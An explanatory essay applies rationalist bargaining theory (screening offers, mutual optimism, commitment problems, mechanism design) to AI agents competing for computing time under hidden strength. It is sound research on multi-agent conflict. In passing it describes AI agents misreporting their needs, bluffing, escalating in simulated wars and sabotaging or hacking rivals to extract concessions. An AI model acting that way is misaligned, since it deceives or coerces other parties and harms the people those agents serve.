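# Bargaining and threats among AI agents with private information about their resources

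## What changes when each side knows only its own strength?

Bargaining theory is the study of how parties divide something they all want, and of what happens when they cannot agree. Part of it deals with private information, which is what a party knows about itself but others can only guess at, such as how well it would do in a fight. Economists and political scientists developed this part for firms, litigants and states. It also fits AI agents, both policies trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward) and agents built on large language models, provided that they negotiate on someone's behalf and can hurt each other, or walk away, if the negotiation fails.

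Suppose two software agents, A and B, work for different owners and want the same block of time on a computing cluster, which they can split in any proportion. *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar negotiation in which neither agent could attack the other. Two language-model agents divided the bandwidth and processor capacity of a simulated mobile network. One acted for a broadband service that tolerates a delay of 50 milliseconds, and the other for a service that needs a response within 10 milliseconds. Each used a private simulation to forecast its own delays, and the agents exchanged proposals until both were satisfied or the rounds ran out.

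The agents can now fight, for example by jamming each other's jobs until one gives up. The winner takes the whole block, which is worth 1 to either agent, and fighting reduces each agent's payoff by 0.1, whoever wins. B wins with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Only B knows whether it is strong or weak.

### The vocabulary

"Weak B" and "strong B" are B's two possible *types*. A type is one version of an agent, including its private information. A's *prior* is the probability it gives to each type before any bargaining, and q is A's probability that B is strong. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) models two states in a crisis along the same lines and assumes a common prior, so B also knows what A expects. That assumption is convenient but rather strong. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on conflict among advanced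 AI systems points out that agents may disagree about the prior, or about how their strengths translate into odds of winning. They might then have to bargain over those numbers before they could bargain over the prize.

The *disagreement point* is what each agent gets if there is no settlement. In the example it is the fight, which gives weak B an expected 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The disagreement point can determine whether an agent has any reason to settle. In a second network-management study, *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management* (2025), the system has a fallback allocation that is the best possible outcome for one of the two agents. If failed talks lead to that fallback, that agent cannot gain from any deal.

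A *threat* is a declared intention to harm the other side unless it complies. For example, B might announce that it will fight unless it gets 0.6 of the block. If A offers only 0.4, the threat is believable from strong B, who expects 0.6 from a fight. Weak B would do better to take the 0.4, so its threat is empty unless it has made a *commitment*, which means binding itself in advance to an action, possibly one that depends on what A does. A software agent's owner could do this by deleting the agent's option to back down.

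The theory predicts that such agents will play a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, which consists of a plan for each agent listing what it would do as each of its possible types. The plans form an equilibrium if no type of either agent could expect to do better by acting differently, given the prior and the other agent's plan. For instance, if A makes a single offer, the equilibrium consists of that offer and two rules for replying, one for weak B and one for strong B. A has to choose its offer without knowing which rule B will follow, so it weights the two rules by q.

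### When both sides know the odds

Suppose first that A knows B's strength, and let p be the probability that B wins. A fight gives B an expected p − 0.1, so B prefers any larger share to fighting. It gives A an expected (1 − p) − 0.1, so A prefers giving B any share below p + 0.1 to fighting. Both therefore prefer any split that gives B between p − 0.1 and p + 0.1 to a fight, and these splits make up the *bargaining range*.

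| | A's expected payoff from a fight | B's expected payoff from a fight | Shares for B that both prefer to a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak B (p = 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Strong B (p = 0.7) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 |

The range is 0.2 wide whatever B's strength, because the two agents together would use up 0.2 in a fight and can share that amount if they avoid one. This result comes from the political scientist James Fearon, who illustrates it in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) with two people who must divide $100. Each can fight for the whole sum at even odds, at a cost of $20. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, so any split from 31–69 to 69–31 leaves both better off.

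The result assumes that there is some true probability that B wins, that the agents don't enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the prize is divisible. Fearon considers the last assumption the most likely to fail, as with a throne, but he doubts that it fails often, since parties can usually compensate each other, take turns or draw lots. Computing time largely satisfies this assumption because it can be divided by the minute.

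The range does not determine the split within it. If A can make one final offer and knows B's type, it will offer the least that B would accept, which is 0.2 (or slightly more) if B is weak and 0.6 (or slightly more) if B is strong. B accepts in both cases, so there is no fight.

When A does not know B's type, no single split is both better for A than fighting weak B and acceptable to strong B, because the two ranges in the table do not overlap. Strong B refuses anything under 0.6. If A concedes 0.6 and B turns out to be weak, A keeps only 0.4, when a fight would have brought it an expected 0.6. The ranges are separate because fighting takes only 0.1 from each side's payoff, which is small relative to the difference in strength. If it took 0.2, the ranges would run from 0.1 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.9, and an even split would be just acceptable to everyone. At 0.1, A must either concede 0.6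 to an opponent that may be weak or make a screening offer, a low one that weak B accepts and strong B answers with a fight. Which is better for A depends on q.

### Fearon's puzzle

This does not yet explain why rational agents fight, because A and B both know beforehand that a fight would leave them with 0.8 between them and a settlement would leave them with 1. Whatever B's type, some split exists that both prefer to fighting. Fearon's puzzle is why rational parties who know this would ever fail to find such a split.

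He rejects several familiar answers because they don't explain why agents would choose something as wasteful as fighting. One is that a fight has positive expected value. Strong B expects 0.6 from fighting, but a settlement at 0.7 is better for both B and A. Another is that no higher authority keeps the peace, which explains why the agents are free to fight but not why they would choose to.

Ignorance of the other side's strength comes closer to explaining why the two sides fight, but Fearon argues that it is not enough by itself, because B could simply tell A how strong it is. A weak B, however, would like A to think it strong. Suppose A offered 0.6 to any opponent that claimed to be strong and 0.2 to the rest. A weak B would also claim to be strong, so A would learn nothing from the claim. Fearon proves more generally that if making an announcement does not itself affect B's payoff, then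 in any equilibrium in which A does not randomise, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of a fight is the same as if B had kept silent. His first main answer to the puzzle therefore requires both private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. This incentive is not peculiar to states. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that let their AI agents deal with one another, lists among its failure modes an agent that misreports its priority or need while competing for a shared resource.

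Fearon's historical example of hidden strength is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders thought their victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. The two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to well over 100 percent, largely because Japan had better intelligence and knew how much a decade of reform had improved its army. Most historians agree that Japan would have accepted a compromise. But it could not just announce that its forces were good, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it. A state that reveals its plans may also fight less effectively.

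Mistakes can produce the same kind of disagreement. Chergui and colleagues report that agents that planned using only average delay, ignoring rare bad cases, broke the stricter service's guarantee 11 times in 200 trials. Such an agent could misjudge its own prospects in a fight as badly as its opponent's. Fearon deliberately excludes such mistakes because he wants to know whether fights would still happen without them.

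Fearon's other main explanation for conflict is that agents may be unable to commit to an agreement. Even if they know everything about each other, they may fail to settle because one of them would have reason to break the agreement later. If B could use its share of the computing time to become stronger and then come back for the rest, A might prefer to fight now, because it has little reason to trust B's promise to stay content if nothing holds B to it. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton applies both of Fearon's explanations to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities or better) and notes that drawing lots has the same problem, since the loser has no reason to concede after the draw unless something binds it.

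Clifton also gives a reason for optimism. Unlike states, advanced AI agents may be able to hand over copies of themselves for inspection, for example, so that a rival can check both their strength and their commitments. But agents may be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can prove things about themselves. Inspection also does not remove another cause of conflict that Clifton identifies, incompatible commitments. If two agents each bind themselves to a demand before knowing what the other has done, their demands may add up to more than the prize.

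### Strength, resolve and endowment

An agent can hide several things about itself, with different effects on its opponent. One is its *endowment*, which is what it holds before bargaining, such as money, goods or computing power. In the trading game of *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), each language-model agent's endowment is some number of units of two resources. Each agent also places its own value on a unit of each resource. These values are separate from the endowment, so two agents with identical endowments could want quite different trades.

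*Strength* is an agent's probability of winning a fight. An agent's endowment may increase its strength, for instance if it can use spare computing power against its rival, but it doesn't have to.

*Resolve* is how much an agent values the prize relative to its own cost of fighting. If B's cost of fighting is 0.1 and the block is worth 1 to it, its relative cost is 0.1. If the block were worth 2 to B, the relative cost would fall to 0.05, and B would hold out for more even though it would be no more likely to win. Because valuing the prize more has the same effect as a lower cost of fighting, Fey and Ramsay treat uncertainty about resolve and uncertainty about costs as the same thing.

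A's own payoff from fighting depends on B's strength but not on B's costs. Suppose first that B's chance of winning is known to be 0.5, and that A is unsure only whether fighting costs B 0.05 or 0.3. Fighting costs A 0.1, so A's payoff from a fight is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 in both cases, and A is willing to let B have up to 0.6. B requires at least 0.45 if its costs are low and at least 0.2 if they are high. An even split is therefore better than fighting for A and for either type of B, and A does not need to know which type it has met. The existence of a safe split does not guarantee peace. Fearon shows that an agent which makes a single demand will often ask for more than the safe amount and accept some risk of a fight, even when both sides agree about the odds.

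When strength is hidden, A does not know what a fight is worth to it. A fight is worth 0.6 against a weak B and 0.2 against a strong B, or 0.6 − 0.4q on average, where q is the probability that B is strong. Anything A learns about B's strength also changes A's estimate of its own value for fighting, which is why Fey and Ramsay call the two sides' values for war interdependent in this case and independent when only costs are hidden. If q = 0.6, A values a fight at 0.36 and would accept a split that gives A 0.4 and B 0.6, as would both types of B. But if a remark during the negotiation convinces A that B is weak, A's estimate rises to 0.6 and it now prefers fighting to the split. Talking can therefore destroy an agreement as well as produce one, and Fey and Ramsay show that peace is much harder to guarantee when strength is hidden than when costs are.

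### What a fight can be

"Fight" here means any outcome that wastes something both sides could have kept. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong among interacting AI systems, defines "conflict" in a similarly broad way. It counts any outcome between agents with partly shared interests where some alternative would make one of them better off without making any other worse off. This includes many outcomes that nobody would call a war, and researchers have studied some of them much more than others.

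The mildest consequence is that talks break down and the agents lose only the gains from a deal. This loss is easy to measure. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) has language models bargain over supply contracts under private information and compares them with ideal rational bargainers, who should agree within two rounds whenever a deal would benefit both. More capable models captured more of the available gain and were better at avoiding contracts that left them worse off than no deal. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Zhang and Chen (2026) had agents compete repeatedly for shares of a fixed capacity without knowing how many rivals they had or what those rivals wanted, but no agent could attack another.

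In a price war, sellers cut prices below cost until one gives way, and each seller's hidden strength is how long it can afford to continue. The evidence on pricing software in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* concerns the opposite problem, collusion. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins in markets with two competitors rose by 28%.

Simulated attacks have had more attention. The same survey describes an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which language models ran eight fictional nations. All five models escalated in some form, even from neutral starting conditions and with peaceful options available. The survey also reports work by Piatti and colleagues (2024), who gave 15 models a shared fishery, pasture or pollution limit to manage. Even the best models let the resource collapse in nearly half of the runs. These models date from 2024 or earlier,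 so we can infer little about present systems from these rates. Sabotage is the form of attack closest to the contest between A and B, but the survey's discussion of coercion mentions it only as a possibility. One agent might hack another to cut its resources or its capacity to operate, and use the threat of doing so to extract concessions.

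## When does hidden strength lead to a fight?

Suppose A can make B one offer, and the two fight if B refuses. A strong B accepts only offers of at least 0.6, and a weak B accepts only offers of at least 0.2. These two amounts are the only ones worth offering. An offer between them gives a weak B more than it requires but is still too low for a strong B. An offer above 0.6 gives either type more than it requires, and an offer below 0.2 leads to a fight with either type.

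If A offers 0.6, both types accept and A keeps 0.4. If A offers 0.2, weak B accepts and A keeps 0.8, but strong B refuses, and A's expected payoff from the fight that follows is 0.2. Since B is strong with probability q, the low offer gives A on average

0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.8 − 0.6q.

This is more than 0.4 when q is below 2/3. A then makes the low offer, and a fight occurs if B is strong, which happens with probability q. When q is above 2/3, A concedes 0.6 and there is no fight.

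If A makes the low offer and B is strong, they fight, and only A does worse than it would have with the generous offer. Strong B expects 0.6 either way, so the 0.2 that a fight wastes comes entirely out of A's payoff, which falls from 0.4 to 0.2. A takes the risk because the low offer leaves it with 0.4 more than the generous one if B is weak.

Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), state the general result for two countries. Let pW and pS be the probabilities that weak B and strong B win, and let cA and cB be the two sides' costs of fighting. The generous offer is pS − cB and the low one is pW − cB. If B is weak, the low offer saves A the difference between them, pS − pW. If B is strong, the low offer costs A the sum cA + cB, because A pays its own cost of fighting and also loses the chance to pocket what B would have saved by not fighting.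 A therefore screens when

(1 − q)(pS − pW) > q(cA + cB),

which rearranges to

q < (pS − pW) / (pS − pW + cA + cB).

In the example the right-hand side is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or 2/3. The result assumes that A has all the bargaining power. If B could make offers too, there might be several equilibria, and in some of them nobody would take this gamble.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) use a version of the same game in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* to show how self-interested computer agents could end up in a wasteful conflict. They expect private information to cause more such failures as developers train agents to negotiate. As an early sign, they cite an experiment by Lewis and colleagues (2017) in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning failed to reach agreement with people more often than one that imitated human negotiators. The experiment is consistent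 with the theory, but an agent can fail to reach agreement for many reasons other than a deliberate gamble on its opponent's type.

### How strength and costs change the risk

The threshold rises with the gap between weak and strong B, because A then saves more by not treating a weak B as strong. It falls as the costs of fighting rise. Only the sum of A's and B's costs matters, so raising B's cost discourages A from risking a fight as much as raising A's cost by the same amount.

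| Chance that weak B / strong B wins | Cost of fighting to each agent | A screens when q is below | Chance of a fight if q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0 |

Suppose each agent loses 0.2 by fighting. If q is below 0.5, A offers B only 0.1, the least a weak B would accept, even though everyone would accept an even split.

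Making fights more wasteful can either prevent them or just increase the waste, depending on q. If q is 0.6, doubling the amount each agent wastes in a fight from 0.1 to 0.2 prevents the fight, because A switches to the generous offer. If q is 0.4, A makes the low offer in both cases, so fights are as frequent as before and each one wastes twice as much.

Fights are most likely when q is just under 2/3, not when q is 0.5 and A is most uncertain about B's type. Below 2/3, A makes the same low offer whatever q is, so the chance of a refusal rises in proportion to the chance that B is strong. The chance of a fight doubles as q rises from 0.3 to 0.6, but is zero when q is 0.7. Evidence that B is probably strong can therefore make a fight more likely or rule it out, depending on whether it raises q past 2/3.

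All this assumes that A's prior is accurate. A chooses its offer based on its prior, but how often it fights depends on the true proportion of strong opponents. If A puts q at 0.3 when nine in ten of its opponents are strong, it will make the low offer and fight nine times out of ten.

A wider range of possible strengths has a similar effect when neither side has private information. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (Taylor, 2024) models a government that offers rebels a share of a country's resources before a random shock changes the rebels' strength. Both sides see the shock before they decide whether to fight. When the range of possible shocks is small, the government offers enough to guarantee peace, and it offers more as the range widens. Beyond a critical range, the government prefers to risk war, and as the range widens further, its offers shrink and war becomes more likely.

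A's offers follow the same pattern if q is 0.5 and the two types' chances of winning both start at 0.5 and move apart. A's offer rises from 0.4 to 0.5 as the gap between those chances grows to 0.2, then drops to 0.3 and keeps falling as the gap widens further. In both models, the side making the offer has to commit to an amount before it knows how strong the other side will be.

### Why talking does not help

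Fearon proved that B's announcements change nothing when the costs of fighting are hidden, and the same argument works when strength is hidden. Suppose two announcements led A to make different offers. Any type of B that intended to accept would choose the announcement that brought the larger offer. Only types that intended to refuse would receive the smaller offer, so it would be certain to cause a fight. A would not make that offer, because A could avoid at least some of the fighting by offering the least that the weakest of those types would accept. Every announcement must therefore lead to the same offer.

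B's announcement can still change A's beliefs, as long as it does not change A's offer. For example, if the announcement raises A's estimate of q from 0.3 to 0.5, A still offers 0.2. Fearon suspects that the result also holds when A picks its offer at random, but says he could not prove it.

The result also depends on the agents meeting only once and losing nothing by making a claim. If they expect to meet often, B may have a reputation for honesty to protect. B can also make a claim more believable by accepting a loss to make it.

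A warning may achieve little if the speaker would have given it even when planning to back down, as Russia would have in the crisis of July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. Fearon reports that such warnings had little effect in Berlin, where leaders knew that Russia had reason to exaggerate. On 18 July the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The Germans were more uncertain about Russia's resolve than its strength, but warnings about hidden strength can be hard to believe for the same reason.

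Germany also had something to hide. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg wanted to avoid looking like the aggressor, so he pretended to go along with a British proposal for a peace conference and did not ask directly what Britain would do in a war. According to Fearon, the British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time it had become harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

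### Can both sides fight because both are optimistic?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Political scientists call this explanation *mutual optimism*. It seems to fit A and B well. If q is 0.25, A thinks it would win a fight with probability 0.6, while strong B knows its own chance is 0.7. After costs, A expects 0.5 from a fight and B expects 0.6. These add up to 1.1, more than the whole block, so no split gives both agents what they expect from fighting.

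In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue that rational opponents could not both choose to fight out of mutual optimism. They illustrate this with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. The two players then decide simultaneously whether to play. If both agree, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each also pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

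A naive Alice would play whenever she rolled a 4, 5 or 6, because she would then win more than the fee on average. But a naive Bob would do the same, so if Alice has a 4 and Bob agrees to play, she can at best tie. She should therefore decline with a 4, and so should Bob. Each then knows that the other will play only with a 5 or a 6, so a 5 can at best tie too. That leaves only sixes, but two sixes tie and both players lose the fee. So nobody plays, whatever they roll. If each side treats the other's willingness to fight as evidence of strength, optimism should disappear in the same way.

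The two main assumptions in Fey and Ramsay's general proof are that war happens only if both sides choose it and that either side can always have a peaceful settlement instead. Its terms may depend on the circumstances but not on what the two sides do in the crisis. Fey and Ramsay use these assumptions to rule out other causes of war, so that any remaining war must be due to mutual optimism. They do not claim that real crises are like this.

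Slantchev and Tarar reply that these assumptions prevent war whatever the two sides believe. Suppose everyone knows that each side would win with probability 0.5 and that fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.25, so that war is worth 0.25 to each. The settlement on offer gives one side 0.8 and the other 0.2. The disadvantaged side would rather fight, but it cannot, because its opponent chooses the settlement. The model therefore produces peace for a reason unrelated to optimism.

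This criticism applies to the computing cluster, where B can start jamming A's jobs without asking A. Fey and Ramsay's assumptions would better describe a cluster whose operator blocked all interference unless both agents had agreed to it.

Slantchev and Tarar also think the dice game is a poor model of bargaining under threat. Alice agrees to play only if she has a good number, so Bob can infer from her agreement that her number is good. In a dispute over a resource, even a weak agent may act ready to fight in the hope of getting a better offer, so the other side learns little from this behavior unless it carries a real risk of a fight.

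In their account, mutual optimism leads to war through the screening offer. They call A optimistic if q is below the threshold, and B optimistic if B is strong. A fight then happens if and only if both are optimistic. Both help cause it, since either could have prevented it, A by offering 0.6 or B by accepting 0.2.

One objection is that A is no longer optimistic when the fight begins. Only strong B refuses 0.2, so A learns from the refusal that B is strong and would now rather offer 0.6, but the rules of the game don't allow a second offer. Slantchev and Tarar answer that this is true only if B has just two possible types. Suppose instead that B is equally likely to win with probability 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and that fighting still costs each agent 0.1. A's best offer is 0.15, which only the weakest type accepts. If B refuses and A unexpectedly gets a second and final chance, A offers 0.4 rather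 than the 0.65 that would guarantee peace, because offering 0.4 gives it 0.375 on average instead of 0.35. A then still fights if B is the strongest type.

Slantchev and Tarar also consider what would happen if A could always stop a fight by making another offer. A would then have no reason to concede anything. If A held the whole block at the start, it could answer every refusal with another worthless offer, and even a strong B would get nothing. They conclude that a bargaining model needs some point at which a refusal leads to war, because otherwise the threat of war would not affect the terms.

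Fey and Ramsay (2011) respond in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* that this definition of optimism makes the conclusion true by definition. The only reason to call A optimistic when q is below 2/3 is that A starts making the low offer at 2/3. They also argue that mutual optimism requires both sides to have private information, and in this game only B does.

For bargaining games, they prefer to say that mutual optimism exists when the two sides' expected payoffs from fighting add up to more than the prize. For A and strong B, these payoffs are 0.6 − 0.4q and 0.6, so their sum exceeds 1 only if q is below 0.5. But A continues to make the low offer until q reaches 2/3. At q = 0.6, neither A nor strong B would do better by fighting than by accepting a split that gives A 0.4 and B 0.6, yet A makes the low offer because it expects 0.44 from it. A and strong B can therefore fight without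 mutual optimism in this sense, as long as A thinks B is likely enough to accept the low offer.

Fey and Ramsay also prove that fights no longer coincide exactly with mutual optimism if B is even slightly unsure of A's strength. Under a standard restriction on what B infers from unexpected offers, a weak B must then sometimes refuse and fight, though the probability of this approaches zero as B's uncertainty does. Mutual optimism is therefore not strictly necessary for a fight, but the prediction that A will mostly fight strong opponents hardly changes.

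Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, go further and describe a war in which neither side is optimistic. Two countries can keep an even split, worth 0.5 to each, or either can start a war, which lowers each country's payoff by, say, 0.1. Each country has a hidden weakness with probability 1/3. A country without the weakness beats a country with it with probability 0.65, and in any other war the odds are even. A country without the weakness therefore expects to win with probability 0.55, which makes war worth 0.45 to it, less than peace. A country with the weakness expects even less from war.

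There is nevertheless an equilibrium in which every country without the weakness attacks. An attack by either side starts a war, so such a country's decision matters only if its opponent holds back, and only opponents with the weakness do. Against those, war is worth 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55, so attacking is better than holding back. War then breaks out in eight of the nine equally likely pairings. There is also a peaceful equilibrium, so whether the countries fight can depend on what each expects the other to do. In another example, two countries that both expect to gain from war stay at peace, because neither would gain by attacking the kinds of opponent that hold back.

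Both sides of the dispute accept the screening calculation but disagree about whether "mutual optimism" is a good name for what causes the fight. To predict whether A and B will fight, comparing q with the threshold is more useful than asking whether both feel confident.

It is less clear how often hidden strength has caused actual wars. Fearon reasons that if it often did, leaders would lower their estimate of their own chances of winning when a rival refused to back down. He says he knows of no clear case in which they did, although they often revised their view of the rival's willingness to fight. He suggests that ordinary errors of judgement may explain more disagreements about strength than private information does.

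### When strength is known but about to shift

Fearon's other main cause of conflict, the inability to commit, does not require either agent to hide anything. Suppose the computing block becomes available every day and the winner of a fight keeps it for good. Both agents know that B is about to install new hardware that will raise its probability of winning from 0.3 to 0.7. Today's block is worth 1, and each later day's block is worth 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the whole series is worth 10. A fight reduces each agent's payoff by 0.1, once. As in Fearon's model of preventive war, the agent growing stronger, B, proposes a split each day, and A accepts it or fights.

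If A fights today, its expected payoff is 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 = 6.9. From tomorrow, a fight will be worth only 0.3 × 10 − 0.1 = 2.9 to A, and B will offer it no more than that. Even if B gives A all of today's block, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2.9 = 3.61 to A. This is less than 6.9, so A attacks.

Both agents would be better off with a permanent split than with a fight. The fight gives A 6.9 and B 2.9, whereas giving A 70 percent of the block every day would be worth 7 to A and 3 to B. B would promise this today, but from tomorrow it could get 6.9 by fighting, so A has no reason to believe that B would keep its promise. Better information would solve the screening problem but not this commitment problem. A is worried about the terms it will have to accept once B is stronger, not about a later attack.

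Fearon shows that the declining side attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are its rival's chances of winning now and later, c is its own cost of fighting, and δ is the value of tomorrow's block relative to today's. In the example this is 0.33 > 0.001, so the condition holds easily. Even a rise in B's chances from 0.3 to 0.34 would be enough, because a single fight is cheap compared with losing part of the block every day. If the agents cared much less about the future, with δ at 0.4, B could prevent the fight by giving up today's block.

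B may also be able to prevent a fight by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon compares this to an old European practice in which states that gained territory let their rivals make compensating gains. For instance, B could hand over some of its new hardware or postpone installing it.

A first-strike advantage creates another commitment problem. Suppose that A and B are equally strong, but that either would win with probability 0.65 if it attacked without warning. Each then expects 0.55 from a surprise attack, so it needs at least that much to leave the other alone. Together they need 1.1, but there is only 1 to share. Fearon doubts that this advantage is often large enough to cause a war by itself. He thinks it more often leaves fewer splits that both sides would respect, which makes any problem of hidden information harder to solve.

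The prize itself can also shift the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon finds that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession causes a jump in one side's chances of winning. A and B can hand over computing time a minute at a time, so they may be able to avoid this cause of conflict.

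## Can any negotiating procedure guarantee peace?

When A makes one final offer, the two agents risk a fight whenever q is below 2/3. Another procedure might do better. B could make the offers, the agents could take turns, or an outsider could listen to both and propose a split. There are too many possible procedures to check one at a time, but *mechanism design* offers a way to check them all at once. This branch of economics studies what rules can achieve among parties with private information.

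The argument relies on the *revelation principle*, which goes back to the economist Roger Myerson. For any procedure and any equilibrium of it, a go-between could privately ask each agent for its type, work out what that type would have done in the original procedure, and carry out the result. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium. If an agent could gain by lying to the go-between, it could also have gained in the original procedure by acting like the type it claims to be, which the original equilibrium rules out. Any outcome that a procedure produces in equilibrium can therefore also be produced by a procedure in which agents report their types honestly.

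For example, in the procedure equivalent to A's low offer, B reports its type. If B reports "weak", it gets 0.2, and if it reports "strong", the two fight. Weak B gets 0.2 whichever it reports, so it has no reason to lie. Strong B would get only 0.2 by reporting "weak", and a fight is worth 0.6 to it. This procedure is *incentive compatible*, meaning that no type gains by pretending to be another. If no incentive-compatible procedure always ends in peace, then no procedure does.

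The agents must also be willing to take part. Economic models usually let each party decide whether to participate when it knows its own type but not the other's, and then hold it to the result. Fey and Ramsay, who apply the method to international crises in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, consider this requirement too weak for states, which can go to war at any time. In their models, either side can still reject the final terms and fight after learning whatever those terms reveal about its opponent. A and B are in the same position as long as nothing stops them from jamming each other's jobs.

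### A buyer and a seller

The best-known result of this kind, from *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983), concerns trade. One party owns an object that another might buy, and each knows only its own valuation. Suppose the object is an hour of computing time and each party's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Ideally the hour would change hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no incentive-compatible procedure achieves this if both parties must expect not to lose by taking part.

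The reason is that each party must profit at least as much from honesty as from lying. A buyer who values the hour at 0.9 could claim to value it at 0.6 in the hope of a lower price, so the procedure must leave it enough profit to make this unattractive. The same applies to the seller, who could overstate its value in the hope of a higher price. If the hour always went to whoever valued it more, each party would need an average profit of at least 1/6, or 1/3 in total. Trade creates only 1/6 on average, so an outsider would have to contribute the other 1/6.

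Without a subsidy, the best procedure transfers the hour only when the buyer's valuation is at least 1/4 above the seller's. A simple procedure that Chatterjee and Samuelson had already studied does this. Both parties name a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, each party shades its price. A seller who values the hour at 0.4 asks for about 0.52, and a buyer who values it at 0.6 bids about 0.48, so they don't trade, even though both would gain at 0.5.

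The theorem assumes that each party's valuation can fall anywhere in a range and that the two ranges overlap. If instead the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. The proof also assumes that a party's valuation does not depend on how much money it has. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops this assumption and finds that efficient trade is possible if private information does not affect the parties' preferences too strongly.

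Conflict seems easier to resolve than trade, because a buyer and a seller may have nothing to gain from each other, whereas A and B both know that some split is better for both than a fight. In the trading model, shared knowledge of a gain makes efficient trade possible. If everyone knows that the seller's valuation is below 0.4 and the buyer's is above 0.6, a fixed price of 0.5 always works. The equivalent for conflict is a fixed split that both agents always prefer to fighting, and whether one exists depends on what their private information is about.

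### Why peace pays every type the same

If a procedure never ends in a fight, B's payoff is just its share of the block, which depends on what B reports or does, not on how strong it is. If strong B received more on average than weak B, weak B could imitate strong B and get the larger share without risking a fight. A procedure that guarantees peace must therefore give every type of an agent the same expected payoff. Fey and Ramsay prove that this holds for both hidden costs and hidden strength, so an agent can profit from its strength or resolve only if the procedure carries some risk of war.

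A negotiating procedure can guarantee peace only if the prize is large enough to give both sides at least what their strongest types would expect to get by fighting.

When only costs are hidden, some procedure can always guarantee peace. Both sides know the odds, so their chances of winning add up to 1, and their payoffs from fighting add up to less than 1 because fighting is costly. Each side can therefore receive a share equal to its chance of winning. If A and B are evenly matched, an arbitrator could propose an even split without asking either side anything, and both would accept it, whatever their costs. If both sides' costs might be as low as zero, peace is guaranteed only if each side's share equals its chance of winning, at least on average.

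This result shows what at least one procedure can achieve, but many procedures do worse. Fearon's single demand still risks a war when costs are hidden, because the side making it can gamble on a larger demand. Fey and Ramsay also discuss a model by Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008) in which two sides alternate offers and either can go to war in any round. This model has a peaceful equilibrium. In the usual version of alternating offers, a side cannot go to war in a round when it makes the proposal, and some risk of war remains.

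### The limit when strength is hidden

Fey and Ramsay illustrate the difference with two historical cases. In the 1930s Britain knew Germany's armaments fairly well but did not know how far Hitler would go. In 1973 Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself but were unsure how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

In cases like the second, each side's strongest type can expect to do well against an average opponent, and the two sides' expected payoffs can add up to more than the prize. Strong B expects 0.6 from a fight, so a procedure that guarantees peace must give B at least 0.6 whatever its type. That leaves A with at most 0.4. A fight is worth 0.6 − 0.4q to A, so A takes part only if

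0.4 ≥ 0.6 − 0.4q,

which means that q must be at least 1/2. Below 1/2, no voluntary procedure can guarantee peace, however many rounds or messages it allows. This is also the point below which A and strong B are mutually optimistic in Fey and Ramsay's sense. A's single offer can lead to a fight without such optimism, but no procedure can rule a fight out when it is present.

| q | A's payoff from fighting | A's payoff if B always gets 0.6 | A's payoff from offering 0.2 | Can peace be guaranteed? |
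|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.56 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.44 | Yes, by a fixed split, but not if A chooses the offer |
| 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.38 | Yes, and A offers 0.6 anyway |

When q is between 1/2 and 2/3, the fight happens because A can make a final offer. At q = 0.6, replacing that offer with a fixed split of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B would lower A's average payoff by 0.04. B's average payoff would rise by 0.16, because weak B would get 0.6 instead of 0.2. If the owners chose the procedure before B learned its own strength, B's owner could pay A's owner to give up the right to make the offer.

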